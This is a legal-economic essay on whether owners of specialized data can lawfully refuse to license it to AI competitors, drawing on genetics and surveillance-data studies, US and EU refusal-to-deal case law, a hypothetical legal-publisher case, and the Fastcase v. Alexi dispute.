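Around 2000, a private company, Celera, and the publicly funded Human Genome Project were both sequencing human DNA. Celera sold access to its sequences under contracts that limited redistribution and required a license for commercial use. It lost exclusive control of each gene when the public project sequenced it, and by 2003 the project had sequenced them all. About 1,700 genes had been available only from Celera, for two years at most. The economist Heidi Williams studied this case in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013).

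Williams compared Celera's genes with others sequenced at the same time that were public from the start. She also followed Celera's genes before and after they became public, in case the company had ended up with less interesting ones. For each gene, she counted later papers linking it to a disease or trait and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test for it. Celera's control reduced this research and product development by 20 to 30 percent, and its genes still lagged behind the others in 2009.

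Celera's contracts, rather than legal exclusivity itself, seem to have reduced later work on its genes. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes whose patent applications succeeded with genes whose applications failed, and found that patents had little or no effect on later work. A patent makes the sequence public, whereas Celera's customers had to sign a contract before they could see it. Contracts that bar competing uses of judgments are more like Celera's contracts than like patents.

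The percentage doesn't carry over to AI markets. A biologist who found Celera's terms awkward could study one of thousands of other genes, so some of the lost work probably moved elsewhere. A legal start-up that can't get American case law can't serve American litigators with another country's law, so a refusal would do more harm. But the start-up has a stronger incentive than the biologist to pay for the data or rebuild it. Williams also measured how much work people did, not who profited from it. Celera never dominated genetic testing, and it turned to drug development in 2002 as selling data lost its appeal. So exclusive data can hold back a field for years without entrenching its owner.

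#### Myriad's variant database

Some variants of the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Myriad Genetics held patents on both genes, and for years it was practically the only American company selling a test for these variants. On June 13, 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA. Competitors announced tests the same day, including some priced at $995 and $2,280, when Myriad was charging up to about $4,000.

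After reading a gene, a laboratory also has to judge whether a rare variant is dangerous, which it learns mostly from earlier patients. Myriad stopped adding its findings to a public database in 2004, so it alone had the largest record of them. Robert Cook-Deegan and colleagues (2013) reported in *The next controversy in genetic testing* that Myriad returned an uncertain result for about 3 percent of patients, compared with around 20 percent in European laboratories. Myriad's position was fairly similar to that of a legal publisher whose judgments are free to copy but whose citator is private.

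Myriad's private database did not keep competitors out. Laboratories pooled their own findings in ClinVar, a US government archive, and a volunteer project asked clinics to send in the reports that Myriad had given their patients, with names removed. Four years after the ruling, Stephen Lincoln and colleagues, several of them at a rival laboratory, Invitae, found that laboratories agreed on more than 95 percent of the variants they compared. Myriad remained a large company, but its income from these tests shrank as prices fell. Invitae sold tests for as little as $250, which was good for patients but apparently contributed to its bankruptcy in 2024.

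The same strategy would be harder against Westlaw. Copyright doesn't protect facts, such as whether a genetic variant is harmful or whether a later case overruled an earlier one. But Myriad's patients were free to share their reports, while lawyers' subscriptions generally forbid them to collect the KeyCite flags they see for a competing service. A rival could instead work out the status of each case from the judgments themselves, as the makers of new citators do. Myriad's competitors couldn't do the equivalent, because they can't tell from a gene sequence alone whether it causes cancer.

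#### Police video and Chinese AI companies

Neither genetic case involved AI. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman study a closer case, Chinese facial recognition companies, in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). Chinese police forces hire these companies to identify people in surveillance video, which gives the companies access to far more images of faces than they could gather privately. Some forces had many more cameras than others when they signed a contract.

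Beraja and colleagues measured how much software companies released before and after their first police contract, and compared companies whose contracts came with a lot of video to those whose contracts came with little. The companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more software for private customers. Because both groups had won police work, a contract's money and prestige can't easily explain the difference.

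This supports the second premise of the entrenchment argument, that scarce data makes better products, more directly than it supports the fifth. The police did not sell facial recognition to shops and banks, and they supplied video to many companies, so the study describes what happens when an owner shares its data. The companies in the study also trained their systems mostly on labeled faces, before general models could do much of the job. Legal AI, by contrast, starts from a model already trained on an enormous amount of law. The closest match today is hospital data, because general models have been trained on very little of it and each hospital could supply it to one developer or several, as a Chinese police force could with its video.

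## The essential-facilities doctrine and the duty to license

A company may normally choose its customers, so an owner that profits from refusing a license may still have broken no law. The US Supreme Court stated this rule in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), and courts have since made exceptions. The most important exception for data is the essential-facilities doctrine, which covers inputs that rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate. American courts now rarely order sharing under it. European courts apply their own version under strict conditions, which they relaxed in 2025 for platforms built for third-party use.

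### American law before 2004

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies, makes it illegal to monopolize a market, but having a monopoly and charging monopoly prices are both legal. A plaintiff has to show that the company gained or kept its monopoly through anticompetitive conduct, and a refusal to deal with a rival seldom qualifies.

Lower courts built the essential-facilities doctrine on *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of railroads controlled the facilities for crossing the Mississippi at St. Louis, and the Supreme Court ordered them to admit other railroads or serve them on nearly equal terms. Courts can supervise such an order fairly easily because the members have already agreed on terms among themselves. The precedent suits a shared archive better than a single owner's. If the drug companies that trained OpenFold3 on their pooled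 structures turned away a competitor, that competitor would have a closer analogy to the railroad case than a start-up that Thomson Reuters turned away.

The usual test for a single owner comes from a dispute between MCI, a new long-distance telephone company, and AT&T, which owned most of the local networks that MCI needed to reach its customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a 2008 report that the department withdrew the next year, quotes the four elements a plaintiff must prove:

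1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

In *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983), MCI won on access to AT&T's local network, which its president testified would be "physically impossible" to duplicate. MCI also wanted to connect its long-distance lines to AT&T's so that its customers could reach cities it did not yet serve. The Seventh Circuit rejected that claim because MCI had not shown that it couldn't build such lines, and building them was its main business. A legal AI company that is assembling its own case law collection, as Legora is, would have the same trouble proving that nobody can duplicate Westlaw's.

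Under *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985), plaintiffs can also challenge a refusal to deal without showing that an essential facility is involved. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. It then demanded that Highlands accept a share of the revenue far below its historical average, and dropped the ticket when Highlands refused. It also refused to sell Highlands its own tickets at the retail price. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Stevens, upheld a jury verdict for Highlands, whose market share had declined steadily. The jury could reasonably have concluded that the larger company gave up immediate profit to weaken a smaller competitor.

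### Trinko and Novell

The essential-facilities doctrine lost most of its force in the U.S. Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP*. A 1996 law required local telephone companies to share their networks with new competitors, which came to include AT&T. Trinko, a law firm that bought local service from AT&T, sued Verizon for filling competitors' orders late or not at all.

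Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion warned that forced sharing may discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from investing, requires judges to act as "central planners" who set prices and terms, and makes competitors negotiate with each other, which may help them collude. Scalia placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and distinguished it partly because Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily and had never sold the public the parts that rivals wanted. The Court wrote that it had "never recognized" the essential-facilities doctrine and saw no need to recognize or repudiate it. It added that the doctrine has no purpose where a regulator can already compel access.

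Scalia relied on Phillip Areeda, a Harvard antitrust scholar, who had called the doctrine "less a doctrine than an epithet." Areeda thought it implied exceptions to the right to keep one's creations to oneself without defining them. He also argued that a court should not impose a duty to deal that it cannot explain or reasonably supervise. The Justice Department's report found problems with every element of the *MCI* test. For example, judges have to decide when the cost of duplicating the facility becomes unreasonable for a competitor, and whether charging a high price amounts to denying access.

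Lower courts have also read *Aspen Skiing* narrowly. In the 1990s Microsoft gave outside software makers access to some features of Windows 95 before its release, then withdrew it. Novell, the owner of the word processor WordPerfect, claimed that Microsoft did this to protect its Windows monopoly. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, ruled for Microsoft in *Novell v. Microsoft Corporation* (2013). The National Law Review's *Applying Aspen Skiing, Tenth Circuit Finds Microsoft Not Liable* describes his opinion's two requirements for liability. The monopolist must have ended a voluntary and presumably profitable course of dealing, and ending it must suggest that the monopolist gave up short-term profit for an anticompetitive purpose.

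Under the profit requirement, the fourth premise of the entrenchment argument, that refusing to license data pays, can defeat the American legal claim. In the earlier example, an owner that earned 100 alone and 70 alongside a rival needed a fee of at least 30. If the rival could pay only 20, refusing would raise the owner's profit immediately. The owner would sacrifice nothing, so the refusal would be protected under *Novell*. A rival that offers 35 and is still refused has a better case, because the owner is giving up 5 now and presumably expects something in return later.

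The American Antitrust Institute, which favors stronger enforcement, raised a similar objection when it urged the Tenth Circuit to rehear *Novell*. The judges had treated the effect on Microsoft's Windows monopoly as irrelevant because the conduct was profitable overall, even if Microsoft had no other legitimate reason for it. The Seventh Circuit was less strict in *Viamedia v. Comcast* (2020), where it revived a refusal-to-deal claim that a trial judge had dismissed because Comcast might have had an efficiency reason for its conduct.

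### Refusing to license copyrights and patents

Much of an editorial layer is copyrighted, and American courts disagree about whether refusing to license intellectual property can ever violate antitrust law. Two appeals courts reached opposite results in nearly identical disputes, in which copier makers stopped selling parts to independent repair companies.

In *Image Technical Services v. Eastman Kodak* (1997), the Ninth Circuit presumed that wanting to exclude others from a protected work is a valid business reason, but allowed plaintiffs to rebut the presumption, which the repair companies did. Kodak had patents on only 65 of its thousands of parts, and its parts manager testified that patents had not crossed his mind. In the Xerox case, *In re Independent Service Organizations Antitrust Litigation* (2000), the Federal Circuit declined to consider motive. It held that a patent owner may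 refuse to sell or license unless it has engaged in illegal tying, fraud on the patent office or sham litigation. It gave Xerox's copyrighted manuals and software similar protection.

If a legal publisher's executives wrote to each other that they must withhold headnotes from a start-up to stop it from growing too large, and never mentioned copyright, those messages could decide the case under the Ninth Circuit's approach but would hardly matter under the Federal Circuit's. The *Kodak* decision also shows the risk of withholding protected and unprotected material together. Like Kodak's stock of parts, a legal database is mostly unprotected, since most of its text consists of judgments that nobody owns. A publisher that refused to supply the judgments as well as the headnotes could not use its copyright in the headnotes to defend the whole refusal.

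### Magill, Bronner and Microsoft

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. European courts also start from the principle that companies, especially owners of intellectual property, may refuse to deal, but they have accepted a duty to license in "exceptional circumstances."

In *Magill* (1995), the Court of Justice upheld an order requiring broadcasters in Ireland and the UK to license their program listings. Each broadcaster published a weekly guide to its own programs and used copyright in the listings to stop a publisher, Magill, from selling one guide that covered every channel. The Court considered the circumstances exceptional because nobody could produce a combined guide without the listings, viewers wanted one and no broadcaster offered it, the broadcasters had no objective justification for refusing,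 and their refusal kept the market for weekly guides to themselves. The order also posed little threat to investment, because a broadcaster has to draw up its schedule anyway.

*Bronner* (1998) made it much harder to prove that an input is indispensable. The publisher of *Der Standard*, a small Austrian newspaper, wanted to pay a larger competitor to deliver its papers through the country's only nationwide home-delivery network. The Court held that less convenient alternatives, such as delivery by post and sale in shops, still count as substitutes. A publisher also has to show that a second network would not be viable for a newspaper with a circulation comparable to the network owner's, so being too small to support one is not enough.

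Microsoft had withheld technical information that rival server software needed to work smoothly with Windows computers. In *Microsoft* (2007), the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's order to disclose it. Previously, a plaintiff challenging a refusal to license intellectual property had to show that the refusal blocked a new product. The court accepted that it was enough to show that the refusal limited technical development, to the detriment of consumers. It also held that a refusal can eliminate effective competition even if some rivals survive in niches.

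### IMS Health

The European case closest to specialized data came between *Bronner* and *Microsoft*. It concerned IMS Health, which sold German drug companies reports on regional sales of medicines. The company is now IQVIA, according to the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD, 2020). Its reports divided Germany into 1,860 areas called bricks, based on postcodes, municipal boundaries, population density, transport links and the locations of pharmacies and doctors.

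IMS had refined this map from 418 areas in the 1970s to 1,000 in 1989 and 1,845 after Germany's postcode reform in 1993. Customers met twice a year in a working group to suggest changes. IMS said the group had affected fewer than a tenth of the areas, while its competitor NDC said the group had played an important role. IMS also gave the map to pharmacies and doctors' practices for free, which helped make it the industry standard.

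A former IMS manager started a competing company and first tried a map with 2,201 bricks. Potential customers were reluctant to use it, so the company switched to maps very similar to IMS's. IMS sued for copyright infringement in Frankfurt and won an injunction in October 2000. NDC, which had bought the competitor, asked IMS for a license and complained to the European Commission when IMS refused.

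The Commission concluded that customers could not realistically switch from the IMS map. Drug companies had organized their sales representatives' territories around the map's bricks, and some had written those territories into employment contracts. A different map would disrupt relationships between representatives and doctors, make sales hard to compare from year to year, and require changes to internal software. In July 2001 the Commission ordered IMS to license the map to every company then in the market. The president of the EU's lower court suspended the order less than four months later, and the Commission withdrew it in 2003 because the matter was no longer urgent.

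Meanwhile the Frankfurt court had asked the Court of Justice when such a refusal would be abusive. In the European Court of Justice's *IMS Health* (2004), the answer was that the map had to be indispensable and that three more conditions had to hold:

- NDC intended to offer new products or services that IMS did not offer and that customers might want.
- IMS had no objective justification for refusing.
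- The refusal would eliminate all competition in the market for regional sales data.

IMS argued that customers' help with the map showed good service and that some switching costs are normal. The Court told the German judges to consider both the customers' help and the switching costs when deciding whether the map was indispensable. If customers depended on it heavily, a competitor with a different map might have to offer terms so generous that it could not survive at a comparable scale. IMS also argued that the case involved only one market, because NDC wanted to compete where IMS already sold its reports. The Court held that a hypothetical market for the map was enough, as long as the map was an input at an earlier stage of production and other companies wanted it.

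The requirement of a new product was NDC's main obstacle, since IMS said NDC wanted to sell almost the same reports. Any AI company whose product closely resembles the data owner's own assistant would face the same obstacle. The case also shows that a scheme for organizing facts can matter more to customers than the facts themselves. Westlaw's Key Number System, which sorts judgments by topic, could become indispensable in the same way if law firms built their own files and software around it.

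A start-up would worry about the timing, because more than three years passed between NDC's complaint and the Court's ruling, and the German judges still had to decide the facts.

### Android Auto and the 2026 guidelines

In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app that helps drivers find and reserve charging stations. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, at first because it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later because of security and the cost of creating a new template. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. Castillo de la Torre (2025), a director in the Commission's legal service, recounts in the slides *Android Auto (C-233/23)* that the authority had tried to fit the case to *Bronner* by finding Android Auto indispensable, because drivers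 had no alternative that was safe and convenient to use while driving.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that the authority did not need to prove indispensability, because the requirement does not apply if the owner built its platform for other companies to use and if access makes their apps more attractive to consumers. An owner that has already opened its platform needs less protection for its freedom of contract and its incentive to invest. A refusal can be abusive even if the excluded company and its competitors kept growing.

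The owner may refuse access if it would compromise the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise the owner must develop a template within a reasonable time and may charge for it. The charge should reflect the actual cost, what the other company needs, and the owner's right to an appropriate benefit.

The Commission wrote this distinction into its first guidelines on exclusionary abuse, adopted on September 3, 2026. They replaced its 2009 guidance on enforcement priorities (European Commission, *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, 2026). The 2024 draft had relied more on presumptions of harm and drew considerable criticism, including a legal and economic critique by Akman, Fumagalli and Motta (2025). White & Case describes the final text as a middle course in its alert *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*. The guidelines do not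 bind the courts.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) list data among the inputs a dominant company might have to supply. They divide denials of access into two groups. A "refusal to supply" concerns an input the company developed solely for its own use, and is abusive only if the input is indispensable and the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from the company that asked. For intellectual property, the refusal must also limit technical development. An "access restriction" covers other cases and can be abusive even if the input is not indispensable. The Commission's examples include cutting off an existing customer that competes downstream and withholding an input the company developed for others to use.

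For owners of domain data, much therefore depends on what "own use" means. A financial data feed that customers run in their own software looks like an input built for others. Headnotes are harder to classify because Thomson Reuters sells them to lawyers for reading but has never offered them as material for other companies' products. The Court of Justice applied the indispensability test to IMS even though IMS had given its map to outsiders for free, but that was two decades before *Android Auto*.

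### An invented case

Suppose a publisher owns the only complete set of a country's court decisions with notes on each one. Its editors wrote the notes, and it owns the copyright in them. Courts put new decisions online, while older ones are in printed volumes and clerks' files. The publisher's subscribers include 80 percent of the country's lawyers. It recently launched an AI assistant that answers research questions, and it has never licensed its data. A start-up offers a market price for a bulk copy with daily updates to use in an assistant that drafts court filings, but the publisher refuses.

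| Condition | Likely result |
|---|---|
| **United States, *MCI*** | |
| Monopolist controls an essential facility | Monopoly power likely; essential status disputed |
| Rival cannot reasonably duplicate it | Fails for the decisions; uncertain for the notes |
| Denial of use | Satisfied |
| Sharing is feasible | Satisfied, since subscribers already get daily updates |
| **United States, *Aspen Skiing* and *Novell*** | |
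| Earlier voluntary dealing | Fails |
| Sacrifice of short-term profit | Depends on whether the offer covered the publisher's lost sales |
| **European Union** | |
| Dominance | Likely |
| Input is indispensable | Fails for the decisions; probably fails for the notes |
| Refusal could eliminate effective competition | Uncertain; fails if rivals with other data compete well |
| Refusal limits technical development | Satisfied if nobody else offers the drafting tool |
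| No objective justification | Likely satisfied |

The start-up would probably lose in both places. In the United States it would also have to overcome the publisher's copyright in the notes and persuade a court to apply a doctrine the Supreme Court has never recognized.

American and European courts may assess the cost of duplication differently. On the rough assumptions used earlier, rebuilding American case law from printed volumes would cost $15.5 million over ten years, or $1.55 million a year. A start-up with 2,000 customers would have to recover $775 a year from each, while a competitor with 100,000 customers would need only $15.50. Under *Bronner* the lower figure applies, so the start-up's small size doesn't help its case, but an American judge might consider the higher figure. The Justice Department's report cites a 1986 case in which the Seventh Circuit found a basketball arena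 essential because building another would have been too expensive for a deal of the plaintiff's size.

#### Facts that would change the result

The start-up would have a much better case if it had used the data for four years under a license and lost access after the publisher launched a competing assistant. *Aspen Skiing* would then be relevant, although the start-up would still have to show under *Novell* that the publisher sacrificed profit. In Europe, the cutoff would match one of the Commission's examples of an access restriction, so the start-up would not need to prove that the data is indispensable. Alexi's dispute with Fastcase has roughly this history, although Fastcase says the license always prohibited competing uses.

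The start-up would also have a stronger case in Europe if the publisher had built an interface for outside software companies and then excluded only those selling AI. It could rely on *Android Auto*, and the publisher would have to justify the exclusion on grounds such as security or technical difficulty. An open interface would help less in the United States, unless the start-up had already used it.

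A legal duty to share would help the EU claim but weaken the US one. Suppose the publisher held a government contract to report court decisions and had to supply them to anyone on request. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would not have full control of the input, so a refusal could be abusive without proof of indispensability. In the United States, *Trinko* suggests that the essential-facilities doctrine is unnecessary where an agency has power to enforce the duty.

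If a fire destroyed the clerks' files and left the publisher with the only copies of some decisions, nobody else could duplicate them. Copyright would not protect the decisions, so the publisher would lose its strongest American defense, and the European condition about technical development would not apply. A judge could order the publisher to supply those decisions without the notes. The start-up would still need to show that competing without them was impossible, which would be easier for a litigation tool than for one that reviews contracts.

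If the start-up planned only to answer research questions, as the publisher's assistant already does, the publisher could argue in Europe that the start-up merely wanted to duplicate an existing service.

### Whether data should count as an essential facility

Scholars who favor a duty to share often start from the fact that many companies can use the same data at once. Brett Frischmann and Spencer Weber Waller argued in *Revitalizing Essential Facilities* (2008) that the doctrine makes most sense for resources that can support many different uses by many people. Shared use makes it easy for data to meet the *MCI* requirement that sharing be feasible, but critics can still object that forced sharing weakens the incentive to maintain an editorial layer.

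*Deconstructing Trinko* (2024), an article in a New York University law journal, criticizes the Supreme Court for casting doubt on well-established doctrines and leaving lower courts a minimal role in enforcement. Some speakers at the hearings behind the Justice Department's report argued more narrowly that setting terms is not always difficult. If an owner already licenses its data to companies that don't compete with it, a judge can start from that price. This works better for scientific text, which several publishers sell to AI developers, than for headnotes, which have no license price to copy.

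The economist Steven Salop proposed a different benchmark at those hearings. A monopolist would have to accept any offer that covered the profit it would lose on customers who moved to the rival. In the earlier example the minimum price would be 30, so the owner would have to accept an offer of 35 but could refuse one of 20. The proposal protects the owner's existing profit and therefore its incentive to invest. But it wouldn't help a start-up that mainly hopes to win the owner's customers with a lower price, the kind of competition critics of data owners want most.

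Opponents doubt that courts can set fair prices. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked in 1990 how a judge could identify a fair price without acting like a rate-setting agency, whose proceedings can last for years. One witness at the hearings said that General Motors and the Federal Trade Commission had argued for 19 years about reasonable terms for selling car parts. Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, thinks only a legislature should decide to regulate a monopolist's prices. Still, judges sometimes set detailed terms once a company has broken the law in another way, as a US court did when it ordered Google to share some of its search data.

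A duty based on past dealing may also discourage first licenses. Judge Richard Posner made this argument in *Olympia Equipment Leasing v. Western Union* (1986), writing that a company would probably not have helped its competitors if it had known that doing so could lead to an antitrust suit. An owner of domain data that reads *Aspen Skiing* and the Commission's guidelines might reasonably prefer never to license its data to AI companies. It could reduce the risk with short contracts that state clearly when access ends, but a start-up would find it hard to build a business on such contracts.

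In *Big Data as Misleading Facilities* (2017), Giuseppe Colangelo and Mariateresa Maggiolino argued that the essential-facilities doctrine fits data badly. The doctrine was designed for bridges and wires, where the facility is easy to identify. A start-up that asks for "the data" might need a bulk copy of old decisions, a live feed or the editors' notes, and each raises different questions about cost and substitutes.

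The European Commission has settled the basic question by listing data as an input, but Abbott (2026) argues in *Competing Too Well* that the guidelines still give it considerable discretion to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful exclusion. The boundary between an owner's own use and use by others seems especially open to this criticism for data, because the same database can be a finished product for a lawyer and raw material for an AI company.

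Jacques Crémer, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and Heike Schweitzer made a more useful distinction in *Competition Policy for the Digital Era* (2019), a report for the Commission. They thought competition authorities could manage access when requests are fairly standard and the terms are stable, but that continuous access may need regulation. Providing a single copy of old court decisions for training would be easier to oversee than providing a citator that a model uses every day, because somebody would have to keep checking that the owner's updates to the citator arrive on time and are as complete as the ones its own assistant gets.

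## Lawsuits over refused access to legal, medical, financial and scientific data

Companies that can't get a domain corpus, or lose access to one, sometimes sue its owner, and did so long before AI. Few have relied only on a duty to deal, and most have also made claims about contracts, mergers or product bundling. These disputes help test the entrenchment argument because each plaintiff had to explain why it needed the data, and each owner had strong reason to dispute that explanation.

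### Phone listings and a search tool

The oldest case is the antitrust dispute in *Feist*, which is less well known than the copyright dispute. Rural, a telephone company, refused to license its listings to Feist and sued when Feist copied them. Feist responded with a claim that Rural was using its monopoly over local telephone service to protect its sales of yellow-pages advertising. Feist won the antitrust claim at trial. In 1992, a year after the Supreme Court settled the copyright question, the Tenth Circuit reversed the antitrust judgment because Feist had not shown that the refusal harmed competition for advertising.

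Rural's refusal to license its telephone listings seems to have done little damage, since Feist published its directory with those listings in it. A refusal to license does little damage if copyright law lets a rival copy the data and the rival can get hold of a copy, as anyone could with a phone book. The same is true of most reported judgments, but not of Westlaw's headnotes. In 2025 a US district court held that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by copying them.

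Ross also brought an antitrust claim, arguing mainly that Thomson Reuters tied Westlaw's collection of public law to its search software, so a lawyer who preferred Ross's search still had to pay for both. A tying claim requires two products that enough customers would buy separately. The court let the claim past the first stage but ruled against Ross before trial for lack of evidence.

A ruling that Thomson Reuters must sell its database and search tool separately might not have helped Ross much. Ross had already bought judgments from Casemaker, so Westlaw's bundle hadn't kept it from getting case law. It lacked the headnotes, and the ruling would not have given a competitor the right to train on them.

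The complaint about bundling has continued since the case ended. Alexi alleges that Westlaw, LexisNexis and Clio sell their AI analysis only together with database access. If so, a law firm that already pays for one database has to buy a second to use another owner's AI.

### Fastcase v. Alexi

The most detailed account of a specialized AI company losing access to its data comes from *Fastcase v. Alexi Technologies*, which is before Judge Richard Leon in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. The parties have blacked out large parts of their filings, including the prices.

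#### The 2021 license

Alexi first approached Fastcase about American case law in 2019, and the two companies signed a license on December 6, 2021. Fastcase agreed to supply the raw text of US judgments and to send new ones every day for an annual fee. Alexi got no headnotes, statutes or secondary sources. Four terms have caused the trouble:

- Section 1.7 allowed Alexi to use the data for "internal research purposes" and ruled out "commercial purposes" and any purpose "competitive with Fastcase."
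- Section 2.2 prohibited Alexi from selling, licensing, publishing, copying or otherwise distributing the data without Fastcase's written consent.
- Section 5.2 let either company end the agreement if the other committed a material breach and did not cure it within 30 days of written notice.
- Section 12.3 gave anyone who bought Alexi the option to purchase the "backfile," Fastcase's entire archive of US case law, at a set price and "with no restrictions." This option survives the end of the agreement.

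The license's ban on commercial purposes is hard to take literally. Alexi has always sold its memos, so a ban on any use in a paid product would have outlawed the service that was the license's stated purpose. But Alexi also agreed to an explicit ban on competing.

#### Clio's purchase of vLex and Fastcase

On June 30, 2025, Clio agreed to buy vLex, which had merged with Fastcase two years earlier. The deal closed that November for $1 billion in cash and stock, according to BetaKit's *Alexi escalates legal fight with Clio by filing antitrust claim*. Clio acquired more than a billion legal documents from over 100 countries, along with Vincent, vLex's AI research assistant.

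On the day of the announcement, Ed Walters, Fastcase's founder and by then a vLex executive, told Alexi not to expect changes to its data delivery. The parties dispute what happened next. Alexi alleges that Clio's lawyers discovered the backfile option while checking vLex's contracts and wanted to eliminate it. Alexi says that on October 20 Walters asked its chief executive, Mark Doble, to give up the option for nothing and said "there would be trouble" if he refused. A week later vLex sent a notice of breach. Fastcase terminated the license and sued on November 26, and the daily updates stopped in early December.

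The option might have worried Clio, which had just agreed to pay $1 billion for vLex. A competitor could get an unrestricted copy of the American archive by buying Alexi, which prospective acquirers had valued at a little over a tenth of that price.

Alexi asked for an emergency order to restore the feed, arguing that Fastcase would only have to go on doing what it had done for four years (Alexi, 2025). Leon refused in a two-page order because the harm was "primarily economic," according to LawSites' *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025). Courts generally reserve such orders for harm that money can't repair later. By mid-January, Alexi had laid off two-thirds of its staff, and a potential buyer that was close to signing a letter of intent had backed away. Damages after a trial are a reasonable substitute for lost data only if the company survives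 until then.

#### The merger claim

In January 2026 Alexi filed six counterclaims against Fastcase, vLex and Clio. Five concern the contract and interference with Alexi's business. The other is an antitrust claim under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition.

Alexi brought no monopolization claim under the Sherman Act. That was probably sensible, because such a claim would have to meet the strict American tests for a duty to deal. Under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, Alexi can argue that the purchase was illegal because the merged company has the ability and incentive to withhold something its rivals need.

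A data owner's ability to shut out rivals by refusing access depends on whether they can get the data elsewhere. Alexi compares the nine million cases in CourtListener, a free collection, with the one billion documents in Fastcase's database. The comparison is misleading because the billion includes documents of every kind from more than 100 countries, while Alexi licensed only American judgments. Alexi's better point is that CourtListener's coverage of unpublished opinions is spotty, but a court will want to know how much Legora's new collection, announced after Alexi filed, has changed that.

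The evidence on incentive is also mixed. vLex began selling its own AI assistant in October 2023 but kept supplying Alexi for two more years. A month after that launch, it licensed Fastcase's case law to DISCO, another legal technology company. Owning a competing AI product was evidently not enough to make vLex cut off its licensees. The change in 2025 may have come from Clio's purchase of vLex, or from Alexi's release early that year of a chat-based research platform called Advanced Legal Reasoning.

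Clio's treatment of DISCO could help separate the two explanations. If Clio still supplies DISCO on the old terms, the quarrel with Alexi looks more like a contract dispute. If Clio has also cut off DISCO, or refused to renew, Alexi's theory becomes much stronger.

Alexi also has to be careful about whether it calls itself a competitor. On the contract claim, it says it doesn't compete with Fastcase, because lawyers who read its memos still need a database to check them. On the merger claim, it says Clio is withholding data from a rival. These positions are compatible, because Alexi admits competing with vLex for some products and vLex never signed the license. But Fastcase now belongs to the same group as vLex, and Alexi is asking a judge to treat the database and the AI built on it as separate businesses in one claim and to worry about their combination in the other.

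Alexi wants Clio to be required to license the database to rival AI companies on non-discriminatory terms. Alexi cites *United States v. AT&T* (2018), in which the government tried to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, partly because it feared AT&T would use Time Warner's channels as leverage over rival television distributors. Time Warner's channel business had offered those distributors arbitration over prices. Leon, who also judged that case, allowed the purchase because he did not believe the government's prediction. Alexi can at least say that it isn't making a prediction, since it has already stopped receiving the data.

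#### The sham litigation allegation

Alexi alleges that Fastcase's lawsuit is a sham, but as part of its other claims, not as a separate count. American law gives companies wide freedom to sue their competitors. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a lawsuit loses that protection only if it is objectively baseless (no reasonable litigant could expect to win it) and the plaintiff is using the legal process itself to hurt a competitor.

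The timing and the alleged warning about trouble give Alexi some evidence of the second element. The first looks much harder to prove. A licensor that sues over a chat-based legal research product may lose, but the suit is hardly absurd when the contract prohibits competing uses. Ross had also accused Thomson Reuters of sham litigation, over a copyright suit that Thomson Reuters later won.

In a response that LawSites printed in full, Clio said that Fastcase "categorically denies" the counterclaims. Clio called the case a dispute over "a straightforward licensing agreement" and said that Alexi was trying to shift attention from its own misuse of the data.

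#### The contract motions of June 2026

On June 3, Fastcase (2026) asked Leon to decide the contract claims without a trial. The motion does not cover the antitrust counterclaim. Alexi had asked the court to take up the contract claims first, and Leon agreed in February.

Fastcase says that "internal research" meant research by Alexi's own staff, who in 2021 used software to help them write memos for clients. Customers of Alexi's newer platform type questions into a chat window, ask follow-ups, and have the software write letters and contract clauses, so Fastcase argues that they are doing the research themselves. Fastcase also says that Alexi breaches the ban on copying and distribution by keeping millions of Fastcase's cases on its own systems and showing customers the full text.

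Alexi also filed a motion. According to LawSites' *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026), Alexi argues that the word "human" appears nowhere in the license and that only its software, never its customers, searches the data. It says Fastcase's drafter described the restrictions as a ban on bulk sale and on offering a traditional research database. It also says the October notice was too vague for it to know what to fix.

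Alexi seems to have the stronger argument about "commercial purposes," and "internal" could be read either way. Fastcase's best point is probably about the full-text cases on Alexi's own pages. Alexi says a Fastcase executive approved these in 2022, but its counterclaims described that approval as permission to give customers public links to Fastcase's cases. Alexi said the links benefited Fastcase by sending readers to its platform, which copies on Alexi's own pages don't do.

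Fastcase also argues that its motives don't matter. It relies on a 2024 decision by the District of Columbia's highest local court, which let a licensor end a license over a genuine breach even if the breach was a pretext. If Leon follows that decision, Alexi could lose its license even if its account of the backfile is true. Under merger law that account would be relevant, because it bears on Clio's incentive to shut out rivals.

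In a footnote that matters to other AI companies, Fastcase accepts that training a tool on its data would not in itself have broken the license, as long as only Alexi's team used the tool to prepare memos. This position is much milder than the original complaint, which asked for the destruction of trained data and model weights, according to LawFuel's *Clio's Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*.

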